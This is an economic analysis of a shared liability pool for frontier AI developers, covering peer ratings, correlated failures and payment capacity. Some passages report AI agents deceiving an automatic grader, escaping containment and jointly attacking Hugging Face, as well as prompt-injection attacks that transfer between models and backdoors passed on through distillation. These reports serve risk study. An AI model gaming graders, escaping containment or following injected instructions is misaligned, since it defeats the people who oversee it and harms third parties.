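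Reactor operators have had reason to worry that frank peer reviews could be used against them. In states that regulate electricity prices, officials can refuse to let a utility charge customers for the costs of a shutdown that better management would have prevented, and a frank INPO report would be useful evidence against the company. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a branch of Public Citizen, also used the Freedom of Information Act to request safety incident reports that INPO had given the NRC on condition that the agency kept them confidential. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the appeals court in Washington let the agency withhold them, ruling that the government could keep commercial information confidential if a company had provided it voluntarily and would not normally publish it.

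Suppose Birch's engineers discover that its monitoring misses some attempts to misuse its model. Reporting the fault would raise Birch's rating factor from 0.9 to 1.2 for a year and cost it $48 million. If inspectors have a one-in-four chance of finding the fault themselves, Birch saves money on average by hiding it unless the penalty for doing so is at least $144 million, on top of the higher premium. The mutual could set a smaller penalty if it charged less for faults that members report and fix promptly. But if this discount were too large, developers would pay little for having serious faults.

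The law already discourages developers, to some extent, from disclosing dangers. Dean Ball, who has proposed private certification for AI developers in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, describes a developer that discovers a remote but catastrophic danger nobody outside the company has noticed. If the danger is expensive to prevent, the developer has a reason to say nothing, because it can later argue in court that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm. A premium that rose whenever a company disclosed such a danger would give it another reason to say nothing.

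The nuclear arrangement avoids part of the conflict because ANI's engineers inspect for pricing while INPO's inspect for improvement. An AI mutual could do the same, with one team that rates members and another that reviews them confidentially, but this would need twice as many experts in a field that already has too few. Requiring members to take part in confidential reviews, without basing premiums on the results, would be cheaper. This is roughly how NEIL uses INPO membership.

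Trout and colleagues suggest a similar division for incident reports. They would make disclosure of severe AI incidents compulsory and set up an anonymous, voluntary database for other incidents, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. This seems sensible for near misses, where the lesson matters more than the company's name. But an insurer can't adjust a company's premium for a near miss if it doesn't know which company had it.

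### Who wants a lenient grade

Developers' reasons to influence peer ratings would depend on how the ratings were used. A mutual has to collect enough from its members to cover their losses, so if ratings set premiums, a discount for one developer would mean higher premiums for the others. Rivals would therefore have a reason to challenge an overly generous rating, but also to underrate a careful competitor.

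If a good peer rating brought legal protection instead of lower premiums, victims would bear the losses that resulted from a lenient inspection. Members would not share those losses, so they would have one less reason to challenge the inspection.

### What an insurer could rate today

Frontier developers have recently started letting outsiders see far more than an ordinary insurer could. "An update on independent evaluators", which Anthropic published in October 2026, announced that the company had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

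OpenAI followed in November with "Our first phase of embedded assessments", which announced agreements with METR, the safety lab Apollo Research, and two organisations that study how models work internally, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These assessors work inside the companies, unlike the auditors that signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to hire.

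METR's first results suggest that embedded assessors can disagree with their hosts. In November, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. But in METR's "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026", Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. In an AI mutual, those developers would be co-owners, so its rating staff would need to see such evidence but be forbidden to share it with the members who paid their salaries.

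Neither company's assessors give it an overall grade, and OpenAI's four have different assignments, so an insurer couldn't yet use their work to compare the two companies. METR works inside both and comes closest to being a common inspector. But if its findings began to determine premiums, the companies would have more reason to limit its access or dispute its wording.

Other ratings are easier to compare but rest on less information. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers in its AI Safety Index, using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company did better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. A developer could improve its grade by publishing more, even if its models became no safer. Disclosure has some value in itself,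 but an insurer would have to check whether a developer's practices matched what it disclosed.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Auditors check a company's agents against requirements in areas such as security, privacy and reliability. The underwriter also insures AI risk, so it loses money if its standard lets through agents that cause many claims, but it earns money when more customers qualify. AIUC-1 is mainly useful for judging products that businesses have put into service, and is much less useful for judging how a frontier developer trains and contains a model before release.

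Trout and colleagues want insurers to combine audits like these with tests of how well agents perform. Insurers would use the test scores in place of claims data, much as cyber insurers learn from hiring people to attack a customer's network. Trout and colleagues also propose a common rating schedule for AI agents, modelled on the one insurers use to grade fire protection. It would assign points for particular safeguards, so two inspectors would be more likely to reach the same result.

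### Legal protection for certified developers

Ball would use certification to replace most lawsuits. He developed his plan, which follows the same pattern as the private governance proposal that Thomas discusses, as a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that explores private governance of AI. Developers could choose to join, and bodies licensed by a state would audit them once a year. Certification would protect a developer from all tort liability in that state unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

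Like Trout and colleagues, Ball thinks courts are badly placed to settle technical disputes. A lenient certifier could lose its licence, and its members their protection, which is meant to make developers choose certifiers carefully. In his example, one developer's poor security exposes the data of hundreds of millions of people, and the state finds that the certifier had quietly excused it. A second developer that used the same certifier also loses its protection, but Ball expects it to find a new certifier easily because it did nothing wrong. This is fair to the second developer, but it also gives that developer little reason to watch the first one.

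California legislators considered a version of this idea in Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. As introduced, the bill would have let the attorney general designate private certifiers and given certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage. It stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in 2025 and does not appear to have become law before the two-year session ended on 30 November 2026. If it did not, supporters would have to introduce a new bill. Weil was still writing about proposals when he criticised licensed verifiers in 2026.

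Full protection would also defeat the purpose of a liability pool. Suppose Birch had a certificate and had not been grossly negligent when the attacker used its model to cause the $100 billion blackout. No court would hold Birch liable, so Birch would keep its $20 billion and its rivals would owe nothing under Friedman's rule. Birch's good grade would leave the victims to bear the whole loss.

A weaker legal benefit could coexist with a pool. A court might treat certification as evidence of reasonable care that victims could rebut, or a legislature might protect certified developers only from punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. Alternatively, the developer could remain liable as usual and its certificate could lower its premium. Victims would still receive compensation, and the mutual would lose money if it certified a reckless member. This last approach is compatible with Amodei's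 position that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits.

### Whether ratings predict losses

The correlation between ANI's rating factor and INPO's index shows that different inspectors agree about which plants are good, but not that they are right about which plants will harm the public. INPO and the NRC had also agreed about Davis-Besse. No US reactor accident has exhausted its private insurance, so nobody can compare the ratings with a record of catastrophes.

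A company's own claims record is even less useful. McClure's *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance* reports that the pools insuring reactor owners' property earned about $47 million in premiums from 1959 through 1971 and incurred nearly $15 million in losses and related expenses. Many policies had limits of $100 million, so a single accident could have cost more than twice those premiums, and a plant without claims might have been safe or merely lucky.

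The mutual could not confirm Birch's rating from claims either. Trout reports that insurers typically aim to pay out 40 to 60 percent of their premiums in claims. If a mutual paid out half, the $192 million and $144 million premiums would imply expected losses of $96 million and $72 million a year. If every loss used up the $2 billion limit, the poorly rated developer would have a 4.8 percent chance of one each year and the well-rated developer a 3.6 percent chance. A standard statistical test with a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference would need about 4,400 years of records for each kind of developer, which would take a mutual with three developers of each kind nearly 1,500 years to collect.

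Insurers can still price a whole group reasonably well without ranking its members. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks caused roughly $3 billion of insured losses, but US cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums that year. Trout takes this as a sign that insurers had allowed for such events in their overall pricing, though limits and exclusions also protected them. He cautions that the figure is weak evidence of how accurately they priced each customer. A mutual could likewise collect about the right total while charging a safer member more than a riskier one.

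Underwriters may also judge customers too leniently. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, so they don't prove that the underwriters were wrong, but they are a reason to prefer tests and inspections to questionnaires.

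Ratings for common failures would be easier to check. If well-rated agents leaked customers' data as often as poorly rated ones, insurers would notice within a year or two and could change the test. A mutual of developers could do the same with security breaches and escapes from containment. But an improvement at one company might not reduce total losses. Trout notes that when one firm strengthens its security, attackers may turn to a weaker one. Alder's better rating could therefore partly reflect losses that had moved to Damson.

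The hardest dangers to rate are those nobody has thought to test for. According to Trout, US insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge before the September 11 attacks. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold relative to the amount insured. Peer reviewers might help most by noticing such dangers first. Their employers would be more likely to let them speak up if the warning did not immediately raise the premium.

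## Whether AI developers would fail together

Reviewers who overlook a danger at one developer may overlook it at all of them, and then several members of a pool could have disasters in the same year. A pool works because this usually doesn't happen. When a mill burned, the Boston mutual could pay because the other members' mills were still standing. But a single great fire put the Charleston householders' mutual out of business. AI developers build similar products by similar methods, so their risks may be more like the householders' than the mill owners'.

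### How correlation shrinks a pool

A correlation, *r*, measures how far members' losses coincide. It is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if the members always have them together. When *n* equal members share their losses, each pays the average. If the losses are unrelated, the variance of that average (a measure of how widely it swings) is 1/*n* of the variance of one member's own loss. Wunderer (2017), in *Asset correlation estimation for inhomogeneous exposure pools*, gives the general result for a pool of loans, where the fraction is 1/*n* + (*n* − 1)*r*/*n*. It follows that the pool spreads risk as well as this number of unrelated members:

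effective size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Six members with a correlation of 0.3 spread risk like 6/2.5, or 2.4, independent ones.

| Members | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 95 | 49.0 | 9.1 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The pool's effective size never exceeds 1/*r*, however many members join. If *r* is 0.3, a pool as large as the reactor owners' would do little better than one with a dozen members. *Implications of Correlated Default For Portfolio Allocation To Corporate Bonds* likewise finds that correlation sharply reduces the benefit of adding companies to a bond portfolio.

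If each developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, *r* is almost exactly the chance that Alder has one in a year when Birch does. If *r* is 0.3, that chance is about 30 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if their disasters are unrelated. Even an *r* of 0.01 makes it 1.1 percent, eleven times the unrelated figure.

A correlation of 0.3 could arise if a shared cause led to disasters at all six developers in 3 years out of 10,000, and each developer also had a disaster of its own in 7 years out of 10,000. Suppose each disaster does $60 billion of damage and the pool splits every loss evenly. If only Birch has a disaster, each member pays $10 billion. If all six have disasters, the damage is $360 billion and each member pays $60 billion, the same as it would without a pool. So in three of every ten disasters at Birch, the pool doesn't reduce what Birch pays. A disaster at Birch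 alone could also weaken the other members' finances.

When members differ in how careful they are, *r* can be modest even if their failures are completely dependent. *Portfolio Allocation to Corporate Bonds with Correlated Defaults* considers two companies with 0.1 percent and 1 percent chances of default, where the riskier one always fails if the safer one does. The correlation between their defaults is only about 0.32. Similarly, if every attack that defeated a careful developer also defeated a careless one, *r* might still be no higher than 0.3.

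Nobody can yet measure *r* for AI catastrophes, but researchers have measured how often models make the same everyday errors. Credit analysts relate everyday similarities to rare failures by assuming that each borrower has a hidden score and defaults if it falls below some threshold. As Wunderer explains, the correlation between scores differs from the correlation between defaults. If the scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3, borrowers with a 1 in 1,000 chance of default have a default correlation of only about 0.014. Six such borrowers spread risk as well as 5.6 independent ones.

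Developers could therefore resemble one another closely and still seldom have disasters together. But the bell curve poorly describes a single flaw shared by every developer, so the true chance of joint disasters could be far higher. Wunderer also shows that analysts who treat unequal borrowers as equal usually underestimate the correlation between their scores. Anyone estimating the correlation among AI developers from a few years of incidents at very different companies could easily make the same mistake.

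### Similar data and similar methods

Frontier developers train their models on much of the same public text and use many of the same techniques. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked at random. Among 349 models on a separate leaderboard, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The members of a pool of the most advanced developers may therefore be more likely to fail together.

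Some of this agreement arises because certain questions have a tempting wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for that in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. They measured how similar two models were by how much space a compression program saved when it stored their answers together, since shared patterns take up less space. On a scale where 0 means no more shared failure than chance, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different pairs scored 0.086, which is about half as much but still above chance.

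*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the pool formula to nine models from seven developers, which judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth only 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The corresponding figure for human judges was 5.8.

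These models were wrong about a third of the time, so their correlation doesn't apply directly to disasters, which are much rarer. Under the hidden-score model, the same underlying similarity would give events with a 1 in 1,000 chance a correlation of about 0.09, and six developers would spread risk about as well as four independent ones. This is a rough guess, because whatever makes models misread sentences may have little to do with the causes of a catastrophe.

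Forecasting errors coincide even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. However, the models are rarely all wrong at once. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. Several members of a pool might similarly share a flaw that another had avoided.

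Developers increasingly use models to monitor other models and to grade safety tests. If these models all missed the same warning sign, each company could release a dangerous model that had passed its safety tests. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that the suspected causes of misalignment, such as training that rewards the wrong behaviour, are not specific to one company's methods. Serious misalignment in one developer's model is therefore evidence that other developers' models may be misaligned too.

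### Models trained on other models' outputs

Developers can also inherit one another's flaws through distillation, training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. Companies routinely do this with their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it with Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

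*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that when one network, the student, is trained to copy another, the teacher, it picks up the teacher's mistakes disproportionately. Rare hidden behaviour seems to pass on less easily. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), researchers gave teacher models a backdoor that made them refuse requests containing a secret trigger. Students trained only on text from the teachers learned many of the teachers' general abilities, even when the text was just sequences of numbers, but little of the backdoor. Students that also saw the teachers' numerical scores for each possible next word could inherit much more of the backdoor.

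Rivals who copy a model through its public service generally see mostly text, so they would probably inherit its common weaknesses more than its rarest ones. The study nevertheless warns against relying on distillation to keep weaknesses from passing between models. The disclosed cases involve Chinese companies copying American models, so they are weak evidence that US developers' models share flaws through copying.

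### Attacks that work on several models

An attacker can hide instructions in an email, file or web page for someone's AI agent to read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack agents this way without the user noticing. In 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models, 464 people succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked on several developers' models and in 21 of the 41 test scenarios.

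*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reported on an earlier contest, also found that attacks devised for one model often worked on others, and warned of correlated failures. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tested 24 frontier models in 904 scenarios, found that every model family was vulnerable to hostile inputs.

But 95 of the successful attacks on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, worked on none of the closed models. Dziemian and colleagues also note that contestants could adapt a trick from one model for use on another, so the results may exaggerate how easily attacks spread. A new kind of attack would probably reach every member of a pool, but because success rates differed seventeenfold, it would not harm them all equally.

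### Common suppliers and common law

Trout and colleagues estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60 percent of the cloud services that AI agents run on. An outage at one of them could interrupt several developers at once, though most of the losses would fall on the developers and their customers' businesses. A break-in would be worse, because it could expose several developers' model weights. Flaws in a common type of chip or in widely used software could also affect several developers. Trout and colleagues cite the Model Context Protocol, which nearly all developers have adopted as a standard way to connect agents to other programs.

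Three model providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments, and insurers worry that a defect in one model could bring claims from many customers at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could perhaps absorb a large loss from one customer but cannot easily price this kind of accumulation. For a pool of developers, the same defect would be one very large loss by one member, which is what the pool exists to share. Market concentration makes that loss bigger without making members fail together.

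Court decisions could also cause losses at several developers at once. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. If a court ruled that developers must pay for harm criminals do with their models, victims might sue several companies in the same year over otherwise unrelated incidents.

Trout and colleagues also worry that agents from different companies could react to one another, much as automated trading programs have set off sudden market crashes. Several developers might then share responsibility for a single disaster. Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than 50 people in the world study such interactions full time.

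### One crime, six models to try

Criminals can try the same request on every model, and they need only one to comply. Suppose an attacker tries six developers' models, each of which blocks the request 90 percent of the time. At least one model will comply 47 percent of the time if the safeguards fail independently, but 10 percent of the time if they all have the same gaps. Differences among the developers' safeguards therefore make a successful attack more likely, but they also make it more likely that only one developer is responsible. A liability pool could then share each loss easily but would have to pay out more often.

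The weakest model may also differ from one crime to another. *DeepSight* (2026) tested 14 models on nine frontier risks, and none ranked first on more than two. A pool's members would therefore gain most by strengthening whichever company was weakest against a particular danger, even if it were the safest in other respects.

### Seven hundred agents, one company

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved many failures at once, but all at one developer. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at METR and the safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to exchange messages and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI did not know about the attack while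 it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a single unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way, so they looked for ways to deceive the automatic grader. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on their message board during the attack quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was out of bounds. Agents that share a model, a goal and a message board are hardly independent risks, so the failure of 700 of them is more like a single failure than 700 separate ones.

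In a liability pool, this would have been one member's loss. The investigators traced all or nearly all the activity to OpenAI's two models, so the other developers could have helped pay. The underlying weakness may be more widespread. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies in general can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments. But companies that share a weakness don't necessarily suffer from it at the same time, and a gap between incidents gives the others time to act.

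### Warnings, fixes and the counting of disasters

Suppose six developers have the same flaw, and each has a 5 percent chance every month of an accident caused by it. After the first accident, there is a 79 percent chance that at least one of the other five will have one within six months. If the first developer warns the rest and they fix the flaw within a month, the chance falls to 23 percent. Shared liability would give the first developer a financial reason to send the warning.

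Developers already cooperate in this way to a limited extent. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the report on the hidden-instruction competition. The organisers gave each participating company the data on attacks against its own models and open-weight models, and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes that test AI. Companies therefore did not automatically see which attacks had worked against their rivals' closed models. A pool could require members to share that information too. Trout and colleagues also think a flaw is less likely to last long enough to cause losses everywhere because developers rebuild much of their technology every few months.

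Some flaws come from one company's decisions, so its rivals don't need to be warned about them. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and withdrew it about a week later. Most companies that build AI applications keep a backup model from another developer, and can switch to it while the first developer fixes the problem.

Shared fixes also carry a risk. The faulty CrowdStrike update was to software that many organisations had installed to improve their security. If every developer in a pool adopted the same monitoring tool, a mistake in the tool would become a shared cause of failure. Members could reduce this risk by exchanging their findings but building their own defences.

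A pool's rules would also have to define whether losses with a shared cause count as one event or several. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to write aggregation clauses, which specify when related losses are a single event. Suppose a flaw in common software leads three developers to cause $2 billion of damage each, and all three have the $2 billion of cover that Trout proposes. The victims would receive $2 billion in total if the mutual's limit applies to the whole event, or $6 billion if it applies to each developer separately. Paying $6 billion could use up most or all of what six members would owe, even if the mutual charged them five times their premiums.

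## Whether members could pay after a catastrophe

A retrospective premium is a promise to pay after an accident, so it is worth only what the member can raise then. Reactor owners have never had to pay one. AI developers might have to raise far larger sums, just after a disaster had frightened their investors.

### Sixteen billion dollars each

Suppose six developers of equal size share liability, and Birch's blackout again does $100 billion of damage. Birch pays the $20 billion it has, and the other five split the remaining $80 billion, owing $16 billion each. If one of them can't pay, the law must specify whether the victims lose that $16 billion or the other four cover it, paying $20 billion each.

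| Peers able to pay | Each owes if they cover the gap |
|---|---|
| Five | $16 billion |
| Four | $20 billion |
| Three | $26.7 billion |
| Two | $40 billion |

If members owe only their own shares, a careful firm knows the most it will pay for a disaster of a given size. If they also cover one another's defaults, victims are better protected at first, but every default raises the bill for the remaining members and makes the next default more likely.

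### What the developers have

Anthropic's finances are public because it sold shares in November 2026. In the third quarter it had $17 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). On 30 September it had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line. Only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash at the end of June (Williams 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*). The share sale then raised $81 billion, nearly all of it for the company, and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*).

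Anthropic could pay $16 billion today. But it has signed contracts to spend about $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within 12 months. Ortutay expects the company to run through its cash quickly if it can't raise more. Williams calculates that its yearly revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that spending.

Anthropic's large net losses are a poor guide to what it could pay. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports net losses of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Most of the third quarter's $23.3 billion loss was an accounting charge, recorded because Anthropic's convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares, had become more valuable.

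OpenAI would find a call much harder to meet. It told investors that third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50 percent to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's operating loss still grew, from $10.1 billion to more than $10.9 billion. A $16 billion bill would equal almost five months of revenue, and OpenAI already spends about twice its revenue. It doesn't plan to go public until 2027, so private investors or lenders would have to supply the money.

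Google and Meta could pay out of their advertising profits. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported a profit of about $132 billion for 2025, and Meta reported about $60 billion. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, raised about $75 billion by selling shares in June 2026.

| Company | Resources | $16 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $146.6 billion available in September, before the share sale | 11 percent |
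| Alphabet | $132 billion profit in 2025 | 12 percent |
| SpaceX | $75 billion from its June share sale | 21 percent |
| Meta | $60 billion profit in 2025 | 27 percent |
| OpenAI | $10 billion quarterly revenue, with a larger operating loss | 160 percent |

These figures measure different things, so they don't rank the companies exactly. They do suggest that the pool's most reliable payers would be Alphabet and Meta, whose main income doesn't come from selling AI models. Both would have good reason to monitor their rivals, but just as much reason to lobby against joining.

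Insurance would add little. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic's policies didn't fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Allen cites reports that OpenAI's cover stops at roughly $300 million, less than 2 percent of a $16 billion call. These policies also insure a company against claims over its own conduct, so they might not cover a bill for a rival's disaster at all.

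Sellers also reports that Anthropic has promised to indemnify other parties for certain losses with no upper limit. If a member went bankrupt, a pool would compete with the parties holding such indemnities. Congress could give the pool's claims priority, but lenders would then charge developers more.

### When the bill arrives

A disaster at Birch would make investors doubt every AI company, including the careful ones. Economists call this contagion. The other developers would need to raise money for the pool just when raising money had become difficult.

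Suppose Cedar and Damson are both careful. Each expects to spend $20 billion more than it earns next year and had planned to raise the difference from investors. After the blackout, investors refuse.

| | Cedar | Damson |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the time of the disaster | $30 billion | $38 billion |
| Next year's spending beyond revenue | −$20 billion | −$20 billion |
| Payment to the pool | −$16 billion | −$16 billion |
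| Left at the end of the year | −$6 billion | $2 billion |

Cedar runs out of money. It would have had $10 billion left if it had lost its investors but faced no call, and it could have survived the call if investors had kept their promise. If Cedar pays nothing and the others cover its share, Damson owes $20 billion instead of $16 billion and ends the year $2 billion short. If Damson then pays nothing either, the remaining three owe $26.7 billion each. Two firms have failed without doing anything unsafe, and one of them could be the safest developer in the industry.

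A wider economic slowdown could make it even harder for members to pay. Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown. They cite the September 11 attacks, which caused about $56 billion of direct losses in today's money but cost the economy about $150 billion in total, mainly because consumers became fearful. Insurers also excluded terrorism from their policies, so airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance terms of their loans.

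The stock market is more exposed to AI than it was to terrorism. By one estimate Trout and colleagues cite, the leading AI companies have produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since OpenAI released ChatGPT. A crash in their shares would reduce the value of investments held by insurers and lenders that had never sold cover for AI. The government might also order developers to disable models similar to Birch's, which would cut their revenue when the call fell due.

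However, lawyers might argue over Birch's liability for years, and markets could recover before members had to pay. But US accounting rules require companies to record a loss once it is probable and they can reasonably estimate it, so lenders wouldn't wait for the verdict.

A large listed company could also sell shares, even at a low price. At a value of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic could raise $16 billion by selling about 1 percent of itself. If its value fell by 80 percent, it would need to sell about 5 percent, which its owners would dislike but could bear. In either case, it would need to find willing buyers. The developers most at risk of being unable to pay are those that already depend on new funding to cover their ordinary expenses.

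### How other pools collect

The Price-Anderson pool caps yearly payments, so the largest possible bill would take about six and a half years to pay. The NRC can let an owner of several reactors pay less in a given year if the full amount would cause undue hardship, but the owner must make up the difference later with interest. Owners must also show in advance that they could pay a year's instalment, for example with a letter of credit or with accounts showing that they could generate the cash within three months. If the industry can't pay on time, the NRC can guarantee the premiums.

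Spread over the same period, a $16 billion call would cost each developer roughly $2.5 billion a year. For OpenAI, that is about 5 percent of the $50 billion annual revenue that Landymore reports. This would be painful but much easier to finance. Victims would have to wait for their money unless the government advanced it.

State insurance guaranty associations, Friedman's model, are even more cautious. States typically limit what an insurer owes an association in one year to 1 or 2 percent of the premiums it collects there. If that isn't enough, the association collects the rest in later years. Many states also let insurers recover the cost from customers through higher premiums or from taxpayers through tax credits. Under a similar limit of 2 percent of revenue, OpenAI would pay at most about $1 billion a year, so it would need 16 years to pay $16 billion. Guaranty laws didn't lead insurers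 to restrain one another, perhaps partly because the payments are small and recoverable.

Clearing houses, by contrast, collect most of the money in advance. A clearing house stands between the buyers and sellers of financial contracts and guarantees that each side will be paid. Every member deposits collateral, which rises as its trades become riskier, and pays into a shared default fund. If a member fails, the clearing house uses that member's deposits, then some of its own capital, then the other members' contributions to the fund. If that isn't enough, it can usually demand more from the surviving members, up to a limit in its rules.

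In September 2018, a Norwegian trader, Einar Aas, could not cover his losses on a bet about the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices. His collateral at Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm fell short by €114 million. Nasdaq paid €7 million, and the other members' default fund paid €107 million, almost two-thirds of what it contained. Nasdaq asked the members to refill the fund within days. Most of the members had relied on the clearing house to judge how much collateral he needed.

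The fund had enough money, and no other member failed. But a clearing house can recalculate its members' risks every day from market prices and sell a failed member's trades to somebody else. Nobody can measure Birch's chance of causing a blackout from market prices, and liability for a blackout isn't a trade that the pool could sell.

The amount of money required is another obstacle. The largest international clearing houses must hold enough to withstand the failure of their two biggest members at once. An AI pool that met this standard for two disasters like Birch's would need $160 billion beyond what the two firms could pay, or nearly $27 billion from each of its six members.

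### Paying before the disaster

If each developer deposited $16 billion in advance, the money would be protected from contagion as long as the fund held safe assets such as government bonds. An ordinary stock-market fund would be a bad choice because AI companies make up so much of its value.

The cost is the return developers could have earned by using the money elsewhere. If a developer expects to earn 15 percent a year by investing in its business, and the deposit would earn 4 percent in government bonds, a $16 billion deposit costs it about $1.8 billion a year. Developers could build up the fund over ten years by each paying in $1.6 billion a year, but if a disaster happened at the end of the third year, the fund would hold only $24 billion from Birch's five peers.

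A capital requirement is a looser version of the same idea. Each developer would hold its own $16 billion in cash or bonds, or pay a bank for a letter of credit that the pool could draw on. The developer would keep the interest but couldn't spend the money on chips. A regulator would have to check that the money was available and not already promised to a data centre builder. With a letter of credit, the bank would bear the risk of the developer defaulting, so it would also have a reason to watch the developer's finances.

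Developers with the least cash would find these requirements hardest to meet. That is partly the purpose, since those firms are the least likely to be able to pay what they promise, but a small developer might be careful and still short of money.

### Borrowing from bond investors

Catastrophe bonds put investors' money into a trust before any disaster. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) estimates what they would cost a developer. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money in an average year and would demand four to six times that as compensation, on top of the 2 percent. The developer would pay 10 to 14 percent of the cover each year, compared with the 6 to 10 percent that Trout thinks insurers might charge.

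If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, together they could buy $350 million to $500 million of cover. Even the $3 billion to $5 billion that the article describes as possible within years would cover about 4 to 6 percent of the $80 billion that Birch couldn't pay. Bonds for the full $80 billion would cost the industry $8 billion to $11.2 billion a year.

Investors would also have to agree on what counts as a disaster. A court judgment is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of computing power, is faster but might not match the damage. AI Frontiers suggests combining them, with the money going into escrow after the event and to victims after the judgment. Another option is to pay when losses across the industry pass a threshold, which avoids arguments over blame but weakens each developer's incentive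 to act safely. Tying the developer's yearly payment to an independent safety score could restore some of that incentive.

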